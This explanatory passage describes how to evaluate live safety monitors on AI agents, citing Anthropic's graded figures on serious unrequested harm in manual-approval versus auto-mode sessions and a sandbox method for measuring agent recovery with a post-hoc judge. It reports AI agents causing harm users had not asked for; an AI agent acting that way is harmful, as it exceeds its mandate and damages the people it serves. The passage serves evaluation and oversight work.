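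Later review can also check whether a live monitor reduces harm. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. Anthropic didn't assign users to the two modes at random, so some of the difference may come from who chose each mode and what they used it for.

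Once a monitor has stopped a run, nobody can see whether the agent would have recovered. To find out how often agents recover, a developer can run them in a sandbox, record some alarms without acting on them, let the agent finish, and give the complete run to a post-hoc judge. The developer can then repeat the same tasks with interventions switched on to see how many failures they prevent and how many successes they turn into failures.
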